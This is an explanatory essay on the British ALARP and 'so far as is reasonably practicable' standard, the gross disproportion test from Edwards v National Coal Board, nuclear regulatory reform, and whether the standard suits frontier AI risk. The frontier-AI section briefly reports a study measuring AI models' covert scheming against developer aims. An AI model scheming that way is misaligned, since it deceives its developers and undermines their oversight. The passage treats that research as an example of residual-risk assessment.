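# ALARP, "so far as is reasonably practicable" and gross disproportion as standards for AI risk

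## What does "so far as is reasonably practicable" mean, and why is it raised for AI?

"So far as is reasonably practicable" qualifies the main duties in British health and safety law. A business that exposes people to danger must keep adding precautions until the next one would take money, time or trouble far out of proportion to the safety it would add, but it does not have to make its work perfectly safe. Lawyers shorten the phrase to SFAIRP, while engineers more often use ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Inspectors apply the standard to building sites, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Some researchers now propose it for the most capable AI models, whose developers have few rules for deciding how much precaution is enough.

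### The duties in the 1974 Act

The phrase appears throughout the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Great Britain's main statute on workplace health and safety. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work, so far as is reasonably practicable, and applies the same qualification to particular matters such as machinery, the handling of substances and staff training. Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses so that other people who may be affected are not exposed to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. The section 3 duty is the more interesting model for AI because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no connection with the developer.

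The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general safety regulator, uses "duty-holder" for the person or organisation that creates a risk and is legally responsible for controlling it. HSE describes the Act as goal-setting, meaning that it sets what duty-holders must achieve and leaves them to work out how. A prescriptive law would name the measures, such as a guard rail of a certain height or a valve inspection every six months. Inspectors can easily check whether a firm has followed such rules, but the rules cover only the dangers their drafters thought of, and a firm that has met them has no legal reason to look for others. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people in energy, petrochemicals and transport to question fixed design rules on these grounds.

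British law supplements its general goals with specific requirements for some dangerous substances and activities, and certain kinds of work may go ahead only with HSE's consent. Inspectors can overrule a duty-holder's judgement by ordering improvements or stopping the work, and a firm that gets the judgement badly wrong can end up in court. HSE prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25, and penalties can include unlimited fines and up to two years in prison.

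### What the test asks

The standard involves weighing a risk, which in this field differs from a hazard. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. An AI model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards hold, so a developer can often reduce the risk without removing the hazard.

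Under the "so far as is reasonably practicable" test, a duty-holder must take any precaution that would reduce a risk, unless the sacrifice involved is grossly disproportionate to the reduction. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide mainly for the regulator's new staff, gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1m to prevent five employees from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, so the law does not require it. Spending the same £1m to prevent a large explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate, so the duty-holder must do it.

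The first precaution costs £200,000 for each knee injury prevented. The second costs under £7,000 for each life saved, but only if the explosion would otherwise have been certain, and HSE gives no probability. Suppose the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding over its lifetime and the £1m removes that chance entirely. The money then prevents 0.15 deaths on average, at about £6.7m per death prevented. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the figure is about £670m. The probability alone could easily change whether the precaution is reasonably practicable. Engineers at a chemical plant can estimate it from failure records, and much of the difficulty with AI comes from not having such records.

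The test also differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both the cost of a precaution and the harm it prevents in money and recommends the precaution only if the benefit is larger. Write C for the cost and B for the value of the harm prevented:

- Ordinary cost-benefit rule: adopt the precaution if B is greater than C.
- Reasonably practicable: adopt the precaution unless C is *grossly* greater than B.

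Take a precaution that costs £300,000 and prevents harm worth £200,000. An ordinary appraisal rejects it. Under the British test the duty-holder has to show that paying one and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, which is a hard argument to win where the danger is serious. So a precaution can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. HSE offers no formula for where "gross" begins, though it does hold that the larger the risk is to start with, the more the cost may exceed the benefit. (British regulators have working figures for this, known as disproportion factors.)

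HSE's wording is not always so clear. *The law*, its page of basic guidance for businesses, describes "reasonably practicable" as "balancing the level of risk against the measures needed to control it". A reader with only that page would reasonably conclude that a firm may stop adding precautions once the next one would cost as much as it is worth. HSE's staff guide rejects that reading and follows the case law. The phrase "gross disproportion" comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which also put the burden of proof on the party that wants to leave a precaution out.

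Even with that tilt towards safety, a duty-holder need not adopt every conceivable control. HSE acknowledges that harm will sometimes come from risks that duty-holders have properly reduced, since the only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity. People may accept the remaining risk from a fork-lift truck, but it is much less obvious that they should accept it when a whole society could be harmed.

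### Two names for one standard

SFAIRP describes a duty to act, while ALARP describes the level of risk that remains once the duty has been met. In practice, HSE treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which must use the statutory words. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for its own decision-makers, explains that both terms call for the same tests, so a risk reduced so far as is reasonably practicable is also ALARP. The government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* likewise treats ALARP as the nuclear industry's everyday term for what the Act requires.

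By June 2025, HSE had put its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors under review and moved the old versions to the National Archives. It does not intend to change the principles of its wider framework for deciding which risks are tolerable, and the statutory duty does not depend on the guidance.

### Why writers on AI reach for it

Buhl and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of its day. They define catastrophic risk as the risk of harm on an extremely large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Other writers set the threshold lower, at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

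Much of the discussion concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reader is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. British nuclear regulation has used safety cases since 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "safe enough". In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treated the risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is at least one in ten million. It is hard to see how anyone could show that the risk from a general-purpose AI model is below such a threshold.

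ALARP requires the developer to say what else it could have done to reduce the risk and why it did not do it. The developer can answer this, at least in part, even when nobody knows the absolute level of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions a possible example from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. The two organisations trained models to reason about written safety rules before acting, which cut the measured rate of scheming (covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. The paper treats the remainder as residual risk, which the developer may decide to accept. Under the British test, the developer could accept it only after asking what would reduce it further and showing that the money, time and trouble required would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

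A second reason to set a goal for AI safety rather than list required measures is that a list would go out of date quickly, perhaps within months. A duty to do what is reasonably practicable needs no amendment when a better safeguard appears, because the new safeguard changes what is practicable. The duty also makes the party that knows most about the system responsible for choosing its safeguards. Buhl and colleagues make the same argument for safety cases, which let developers choose the methods that suit a particular model.

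Feakins and colleagues also raise a problem with severity. Safety engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite and the assessment becomes useless. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may deploy once further risk reductions would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is truly infinite, any cut in its probability is worth an infinite amount. No finite cost could then be disproportionate, and the developer would have to take every precaution, including not building the model. ALARP helps only if somebody gives the harm a finite weight, or compares measures by judgement without multiplying probability by severity.

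### What makes AI a hard case

In most ALARP decisions in Britain, an inspector compares the firm's controls with good practice instead of weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Good practice means the controls that HSE already recognises as satisfying the law, and the inspector expects the firm to match them or do at least as well by other means. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves the fuller analysis for unusual work that has no established good practice and for work that could end in disaster, and frontier AI fits both descriptions.

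HSE has a procedure for new technology. The duty-holder follows any relevant good practice, then asks what more it could do, and the presumption is that it will do it. It compares risk with sacrifice from first principles only after these steps, often by professional judgement and sometimes with a formal cost-benefit analysis. The test therefore still applies to AI despite the lack of good practice, but without the step that settles most cases. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) pointed out that no standard fixes how much assurance a frontier model needs, which leaves developers to decide for themselves. A year later, Feakins and colleagues still found no established standards from which a developer could derive its safety requirements. Without such standards, an inspector has nothing to check the developer's judgement against, which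 weakens the duty.

The accident record for AI is thin too. HSE counted 126 work-related deaths in Great Britain in 2025/26, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Great Britain remains among safest places to work*. Regulators can learn a good deal from these and earlier deaths about which kinds of work kill people and how often. No comparable series exists for AI catastrophes. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that there is still disagreement about what the risks from AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Applying the test requires answers to more or less these questions.

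### Does the law already require it?

No British law in force in December 2026 applies the test specifically to frontier models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

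The 1974 Act applies to AI in the workplace. HSE takes the view that the Act applies whatever technology a business uses, so an employer whose AI system affects safety at work must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. In a ministerial answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces under the title *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, the government confirmed that section 6 of the Act, on the safety of articles for use at work, applies to AI and machine learning software. The supplier must devise tests good enough to show that the product is safe. Section 6 is probably the closest that existing law comes to covering a model developer, but it is limited to articles for use at work, and the worry about frontier models includes a stranger who uses one at home to help build a weapon. The broad words of section 3 arguably cover a developer's conduct in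 Britain, but HSE describes its role in AI mainly in terms of workplaces and the equipment in them.

In October 2026 the government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Powers of inspection are different from a general duty to reduce risk. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026). The government wants international agreement on safeguards first, through its presidency of the G20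 in 2027.

The committee wants more, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It also says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. That is in tension with the 1974 model, in which the duty-holder first decides what risk to leave in place and the regulator and the courts review that decision. How strict the new duty would be depends on its wording. A duty to prevent harm so far as is reasonably practicable would extend a familiar British standard to a new industry, while an unqualified duty would be far stricter than anything in sections 2 and 3.

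## Where did the gross disproportion test come from, and is it still good law?

The phrase "gross disproportion" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal decision on a claim for damages over a miner's death, and does not appear in the 1974 Act. Regulators have based their guidance on it, although a Supreme Court judge criticised it in 2011 and a government review proposed dropping it in 2025.

### The death at Marine Colliery

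Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in south Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of rock fell from its side and killed him. The wall there was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. The fireclay contained a fossilised tree, which formed what miners call a glassy slant, a smooth and slippery layer that does not bond with the surrounding rock.

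The National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's nationalised mines, owned the colliery. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. If an owner failed to do so, its only defence to a claim for damages was to prove that avoiding or preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable, and showing that it had been careful was not enough.

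It argued that the wall had looked firm and had shown no sign of a hidden fault. It also argued that if the law required support here, it would require support along every roadway in every mine, which would cost far too much.

The court found against the Board, which had costed shoring up every roadway when only those that needed support were at issue. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case summary from a legal advice organisation, records two more damaging facts. More than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, and the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this one, so the Board could hardly prove the result of a comparison it had not made.

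Lord Justice Asquith said the Board should have weighed the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk "insignificant" beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident.

Under the timing rule, an owner cannot ignore a danger for years and then hire an expert after a fatal accident to show that propping would have been poor value. A court should also judge the risk as it appeared before the accident, because a glassy slant looks much more probable once it has killed someone.

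It is less clear whether the word "gross" affected the outcome of the case. The Board had made no computation, so it would presumably have lost even if the law had required only ordinary disproportion. English courts must follow the reasoning that a higher court needed to reach its decision, but the rest of the judgment is only persuasive. Asquith's "gross" is therefore arguably only persuasive, although later courts and regulators have generally treated his whole formula as the law.

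### A second roof fall, with the opposite result

The phrase "reasonably practicable" was already familiar in 1949. Parliament had used it in the 1911 Act, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had considered it in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* in 1938. The Lords considered it again in 1954 in *Marshall v Gotham*, a case with facts very similar to those of *Edwards*.

A miner died when part of the roof of a gypsum mine fell on him. ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954) attributes the fall to slickenside, a polished surface within the rock along which a slab can slide. The regulations required the roof to be secure so far as was reasonably practicable. The company had its men tap the roof to find loose rock but used no props. Lord Tucker, who had heard *Edwards* in the Court of Appeal, was one of the five judges who heard the appeal.

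This time the mine owner won. Lord Reid reasoned that the danger was very rare, that propping would have involved considerable but not prohibitive trouble and expense, and that props would have fallen well short of full protection. The court in *Edwards* had no such evidence about either the risk or the burden of reducing it.

Lord Reid said that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances, and that courts should be slow to call a precaution unreasonable when lives are at stake. He did not use the word "gross", and his test, though it still favours safety, is looser than Asquith's. If the danger was remote and the precaution unreliable, Lord Reid might excuse an employer when the cost was only somewhat above the benefit, whereas Asquith's test would require a much larger gap.

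Parliament reused the phrase in 1974 without defining it. When Parliament repeats words that judges have already interpreted, courts often presume that it intends the same meaning. That presumption does not settle much here, because an earlier Court of Appeal judgment used the word "gross" and an earlier House of Lords decision did not.

### Who has to prove what

The 1974 Act is much clearer on the burden of proof. Under section 40, a defendant accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The House of Lords had reached a similar position for civil claims under the Factories Act in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1967).

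*R v Chargot* (2008) shows how far this helps a prosecutor. A worker on a building site died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and its load buried him. The employer complained that the prosecution had not identified what it should have done differently. The House of Lords held that the prosecution only had to prove that the employer had exposed people to a risk to their health or safety. The employer then had to prove that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Lord Hope added that the risk must be real, and that the Act does not require employers to eliminate trivial or fanciful dangers.

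Foreseeability also limits the duty. In *Austin Rover v HM Inspector of Factories*, reported in 1990, a contractor's employee died in a flash fire while cleaning beneath a paint booth at a car factory. The contractor's men had used a flammable solvent against their instructions, and the Lords held that the car maker was not guilty because it had no reason to expect this. The case digest *Edwards v National Coal Board* lists the relevant factors from *Austin Rover* as the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of the preventive measures.

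The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose an inspector thinks a further safeguard would have been worthwhile, the company thinks it would have been a waste of money, and the data support neither view. The company would win if the inspector had to prove the point, but it loses because section 40 puts the burden on the company. Changing "grossly disproportionate" to "disproportionate" would not change the result, because the company cannot prove either.

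### The Supreme Court's criticism

The most serious challenge to the test came in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* in 2011. Stephanie Baker had worked in a knitting factory and lost some of her hearing. The noise was mostly between 85 and 90 decibels, below the level an official code of practice had treated as the limit since 1972. She relied on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal found in her favour, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two.

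At paragraph 84, Lord Mance rejected the idea that an employer must show gross disproportion. The law firm Burges Salmon's commentary, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, quotes him as calling this requirement "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". He reasoned that the statute requires the employer to show only that it did everything reasonably practicable. He also thought the relevant considerations were largely the same as in an ordinary negligence claim, where a court weighs the danger against the burden of the precautions.

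Lord Mance's criticism of gross disproportion probably does not bind other courts. The majority held that "safe" was a relative term, to be judged by the standards of the time. On that reading the factory was safe enough, so the result did not depend on what was reasonably practicable. His discussion of practicability could still be read as an alternative ground for the decision, which would give it more weight. *Baker* was also a civil claim under an older Act, although the words in dispute were the same ones that Parliament used in 1974.

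Still, lower courts take considered remarks by Supreme Court judges seriously, and a defendant charged under the 1974 Act would have good reason to cite this one. There is also a strong textual argument for it, since Parliament could have written "grossly" and did not. However, HSE's staff guidance continued to use gross disproportion long after 2011. The statutory phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" survived a separate challenge by the European Commission in 2007.

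Gross disproportion still appears to be the working rule, but on weaker authority than most safety guidance suggests. The reviewers who wanted to abolish it in 2025 asked for legislation, which suggests they did not think *Baker* had already abolished it.

### Recommendation 8

The nuclear industry brought the question back. In 2025 Keir Starmer's government set up a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading. In an early paper, the taskforce said that many stakeholders wanted a fresh look at how the industry applied ALARP, particularly the meaning of "reasonably practicable". *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the taskforce's final report, followed in November 2025 with 47 recommendations. It put risk aversion first among three regulatory causes of high cost and delay, and suggested that the same causes operate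 in other sectors.

Recommendation 8 would replace the *Edwards* test. As Burges Salmon quote it, the government should make regulations under the 1974 Act so that the question is no longer whether a measure is grossly disproportionate but "what is proportionate", after considering several aspects of the level of risk. (One of the proposed factors is the effect on a "desirable activity".)

The choice of test matters in practice for precautions that cost somewhat more than they are worth, like the earlier example of paying £300,000 to prevent £200,000 of harm. Under a plain proportionality test, the duty-holder would have a much better chance of justifying a refusal, but success would not be certain, because a court could still consider how bad the harm might be and how reliable the estimates were.

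However, the *Edwards* wording explains less of the industry's trouble than one might expect. The Review mainly complained that nuclear firms and regulators insist on expensive measures that achieve almost nothing. The existing test does not require such measures, because almost any real cost is grossly disproportionate to a negligible benefit. If firms and regulators demand them anyway, the cause is more likely to be caution, habit or fear of blame, and changing the test's wording might not help much. Supporters of the recommendation could reply that people are over-cautious partly because nobody knows where "gross" begins, and that a clearer rule would give them the confidence to reject such measures.

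### What the government promised

The UK government replied on 13 March 2026 in *Building our nuclear nation*. It had already accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but on this one it made a narrower commitment, to define "grossly disproportionate" so that employers in the nuclear industry could tell what the term meant in practice. It noted that no legislation defines the term. It would consult by summer 2026 and intended to finish any changes before the end of the year.

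A definition of "grossly disproportionate" would keep the test and make it more precise, whereas Fingleton wanted to replace it. In the annex to its response, however, the government promised to clarify the legal definition of *proportionality*, "having regard to" Recommendation 8, so regulations drafted from the annex could end up fairly close to what Fingleton asked for. The government also misstated the existing test, plainly by mistake, by swapping cost and benefit, so that a firm would have to act unless the *benefit* was grossly disproportionate to the cost. Read literally, that would excuse firms from the most worthwhile precautions.

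The Review also referred to section 50 of the 1974 Act, while the government referred to section 15. The two references are largely consistent, since section 15 gives ministers the power to make health and safety regulations and section 50 deals with how they exercise it. Ministers can therefore change the test without a new Act of Parliament. Section 15 also lets them modify the general duties for a particular class of case, so "reasonably practicable" could come to mean something different at a nuclear power station than at a chemical works.

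The government said it would consult industry and trade unions to make sure that no option reduced the protection of workers or the public. That condition is hard to reconcile with a real change to the test. If the law stops requiring some precautions that reduce risk, and firms stop taking them, some people will be less well protected. The condition is easy to meet only if the new definition restates the present law, or if the precautions that firms drop did no good.

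### What has happened since

Progress has been slow. The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's planned legislation, included a Nuclear Regulation Bill. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*, an article by the barristers' group 39 Essex Chambers, listed Recommendation 8 among the reforms the bill might include. On 11 June the energy minister, Michael Shanks, told Parliament that his department was still working on the bill and that he expected all the reforms to be complete by the end of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Power* (2026).

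By the end of September, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. That delay fits another promise in the March response, that an expert panel would define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector by June. In late November, Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, still gave the end of 2027 as the overall deadline. Neither article mentions a consultation on "grossly disproportionate" or a draft definition. With the year almost over, the government looks unlikely to finish the change on its original timetable.

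The regulator has moved faster on matters it controls. On 27 July, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) opened a consultation on its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases. nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave a closing date of 18 September and a target publication date of December. This exercise is separate from the one on the statutory test. ONR can change what its inspectors look for, but not what the 1974 Act requires. The UK government's *Nuclear industry principles* (2025) stated that the principles on ALARP it published for the industry in November 2025 also left the legal duties unchanged.

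The prime minister and chancellor have also changed. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) calls Starmer the "then" prime minister and John Healey the current chancellor, in place of Rachel Reeves. The new leaders may keep the policy, and they are under pressure to do so. In November the Commons energy committee backed a larger role for nuclear power and named regulatory reform as one of the conditions for success, as nuclear-news' *MPs Call For UK To End Uncertainty With New Nuclear Roadmap* (2026) reported.

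### Objections to the reform

Anti-nuclear campaigners object to the whole programme. Sophie Bolt, general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, argued in Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026) that Britain has strict nuclear rules because nuclear power is inherently dangerous, and that cutting them will make the industry more so. She cited the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Her argument is about deregulation in general and does not show that keeping the word "gross" in the test prevents accidents, but it does explain why people who live near reactors might want the law to err on the side of spending too much on safety.

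Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government's case rests on assumption, plays down safety risks and denies any trade-offs. They also suspect a military motive, because a civil nuclear industry helps to sustain the skills and suppliers that Britain needs to build nuclear submarines. Their criticism about trade-offs seems the strongest on Recommendation 8, because the government promises to relax a safety test without reducing anyone's safety.

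Trade unions have a more direct interest, since their members work on the sites and are the first people the 1974 Act protects. The promised consultation would be their main chance to argue over the wording. The Nuclear Industry Association, which represents the companies, has welcomed the government's plans. Its chief executive, Tom Greatrex, described the rules on proportionality as a 50-year-old framework that needed updating.

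### What this means for AI

Anyone who proposes the British test for frontier models has to decide which version they mean. Feakins and colleagues use the *Edwards* rule, while Lord Mance and Fingleton would have asked for less. A bill that copied "so far as is reasonably practicable" from the 1974 Act would carry over this disagreement, and a well-funded AI company would have good reason to take the point to the Supreme Court. Parliament could avoid this by putting "grossly" into the statute, or by leaving it out and explaining which test should apply instead.

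The rest of what *Edwards* established is more settled, and may matter more for AI. A developer under such a duty would have to compare risk and sacrifice before it released a model, and would have to prove its case if a regulator challenged it. Where nobody has good figures for the risk, the burden of proof would probably decide more disputes than the size of the permitted disproportion. It would not decide all of them, because under *Chargot* the regulator must first show that the risk is real, and a developer that thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy would surely dispute that first.

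## How do British regulators decide whether a risk is low enough?

Neither *Edwards* nor the 1974 Act explains how to do the weighing the law requires, so HSE and ONR have developed a procedure. An inspector first places the risk in one of three bands. The remaining steps are the same as for new technology: good practice, further measures, judgement and, if judgement does not settle the matter, cost-benefit analysis (CBA). Few cases reach CBA, but it is the only stage at which regulators have quantified "gross" disproportion.

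### The three regions

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (R2P2, 2001) sets out the bands, known as tolerability regions. HSE first published the bands in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended them to all the work it regulates.

- **Unacceptable.** HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the duty-holder can bring the risk down or there is some exceptional reason to keep the activity going.
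- **Tolerable if ALARP.** People put up with the risk for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, as long as the duty-holder assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is about as small as those that people ignore in daily life, and HSE does not usually press for more.

HSE puts the top of the broadly acceptable region at an individual risk of death of 1 in a million per year. The unacceptable region begins at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It describes all these figures as guidelines, to be used with common sense.

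The upper limits are very loose. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing died in accidents at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Even in these dangerous industries, the death rate was less than a tenth of the limit for workers. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control and because a hazard near them would usually have caused a public outcry already. Most arguments are therefore about risks in the middle region, where the duty-holder has to show that it has done enough.

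The legal duty applies in all three regions. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, points out that a company may have done everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk. Even a tiny risk may break the law if the company has ignored a cheap precaution. ONR uses the regions mainly to decide where its inspectors should spend their time.

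ONR now wants to make that use more explicit. In its July consultation, ONR (2026) proposed replacing its Basic Safety Objectives, which mark the top of the broadly acceptable region, with "Regulatory Focus Levels". Under the proposal, inspectors should not ask for further improvements once a site meets these levels. Several of the new levels are also higher than the old objectives. The level for the yearly radiation dose to a person off the site, for example, would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. A site below the new level would still have a legal duty to make any cheap reductions it could, but it is unclear who would enforce that duty. ONR plans to update its risk framework again after the government's expert panel on tolerable nuclear risk delivers its findings, which are already late.

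### Good practice comes before any estimate

The order of the first two steps matters less than it seems, because HSE expects good practice as a minimum whatever the risk estimate. A company cannot justify leaving out a standard safeguard by calculating that its risk is broadly acceptable. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), recommends a sequence that puts good practice before any comparison with the limits, which it borrows from the Irish energy regulator.

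HSE relies on good practice because it assumes that the people who adopted a standard balanced cost and risk correctly at the time, so a company that follows the standard need not weigh them again. This works only if the standard is up to date and fits the company's circumstances.

ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes of Practice come first because they have a special legal status. Regulators' published guidance comes next, followed by documents from standards bodies, professional institutes and industry groups, and finally by well-established unwritten practice. "Good" here means good enough to satisfy the law, which may be well below the best practice in use. HSE likewise tells its staff not to enforce a higher standard merely because a few employers have adopted it.

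Regulators use good practice as a tool, but the law does not prescribe it. Wangmo reported that ONR emphasises this in its new policy on how its inspectors use good practice. A court would ultimately decide whether a duty-holder that chose another method had done enough.

### Two questions for the duty-holder

In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, the operator's next step was to ask "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE has since withdrawn that document, but ONR gives its inspectors almost the same questions. A company should list the possible measures before it argues about their cost. Otherwise it could avoid considering the awkward ones, much as the National Coal Board never considered supporting the wall that killed Joseph Edwards.

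ONR expects the list to start with the safest option and to include partial measures and combinations. Removing a hazard is better than reducing it, and reducing it is better than controlling it. A plant's operator might replace a flammable hydraulic fluid with a non-flammable one, or keep less of a toxic chemical on site, before considering alarms and operating procedures.

HSE's instructions to its major-hazard inspectors add two rules for working through the list. The company must adopt every measure, or combination of measures, that is reasonably practicable, so it cannot pick a much cheaper option that protects people less well. It must also count any new risk that a measure creates. Storing a chemical in drums instead of one large tank makes a site safer for its neighbours, but workers have to keep changing the drums, and the added danger to the workers reduces the benefit.

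If neither the operator nor the inspectors can think of another sensible measure, HSE treats the risk as ALARP. That seems reasonable for a chemical plant, where engineers have had decades to work out what can go wrong. It is less reassuring for a new technology, where people may have no more measures to suggest only because they don't know much about it yet.

The comparison is usually informal. ONR calls the test "primarily a qualitative one" and does not expect a cost-benefit analysis in most cases. HSE thinks professional judgement is enough for many decisions at major-hazard sites, perhaps with a crude calculation to help. Estimates of how often a major accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, which is one reason not to rely too heavily on the numbers.

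Slides from a pipeline operators' meeting (UKOPA, 2006) advised that risks usually need to be quantified in novel situations. But those situations have the least data, so the calculations are least reliable there.

### How much disproportion is "gross"?

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft for judging companies' calculations, gives the test as a formula. A measure is not reasonably practicable if:

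cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

A disproportion factor of 1 gives the ordinary cost-benefit rule. If the factor is 10, a company may refuse a safety measure only if it costs more than ten times the value of the harm it would prevent.

Gross disproportion has no fixed factor. HSE's current guide to CBA says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider when deciding whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, and that HSE has no algorithm for it either. Inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE put to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1987. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high.

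The figure of 10 has lasted, although people use it in quite different ways.

| Source | Kind of risk | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sizewell B inquiry | Workers | Up to 3 |
| Sizewell B inquiry | Public, low risk | About 2 |
| Sizewell B inquiry | Public, high risk | About 10 |
| HSE's instructions to major-hazard inspectors | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| HSE's instructions to major-hazard inspectors | Boundary of the unacceptable region | At least 10 |
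| HSE's 2004 draft checklist | Explosion that could kill 20 people | More than 10 unlikely |
| UKOPA | Pipelines | 10, unless the operator has its own value |

So a factor of 10 is a minimum in one HSE document and close to a maximum in another, while pipeline operators use it as a standard value. The difference could easily decide a case. If a plant lies close to the unacceptable region and a measure would cost 15 times its benefit, the operator could cite the draft checklist and refuse, but an inspector who followed the instructions for major hazards could still insist. The instructions also drop Locke's distinction between workers and the public, which makes a large difference to workers at high risk.

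### What it means to put a price on a death

The benefit side of the formula needs a value of preventing a fatality, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. HSE explains that a value of £1m means an average person would pay about £10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10 for that reduction, together they would spend £1m and prevent one death on average. This value is not the price of a life, and it does not determine how much compensation a court should award a family or how much a rescue service should spend on a trapped miner.

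HSE took its £1m benchmark in 2001 from the government's appraisals of road schemes. It doubled the value for deaths from cancer because it thought people would pay more to avoid them. By 2008, its guidance for chemical sites put the ordinary figure at about £1.65m. UKOPA adjusts the 2001 figure for inflation, to about £2.5m in 2025 money, and treats the result as a minimum. Under UKOPA's factor of 10, a pipeline operator could have to spend up to £25m for each death it expects to prevent.

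The current official figure is slightly lower. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for each fatal injury, in 2025 prices. About £1.69m of this is the human cost and the other £570,000 is financial, including lost output and legal costs. It therefore estimates what a death at work costs society, which is a little broader than what people would pay to reduce a risk. HSE recommends the figure for most of its own cost-benefit analyses of safety measures.

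### The explosion at the chemical plant

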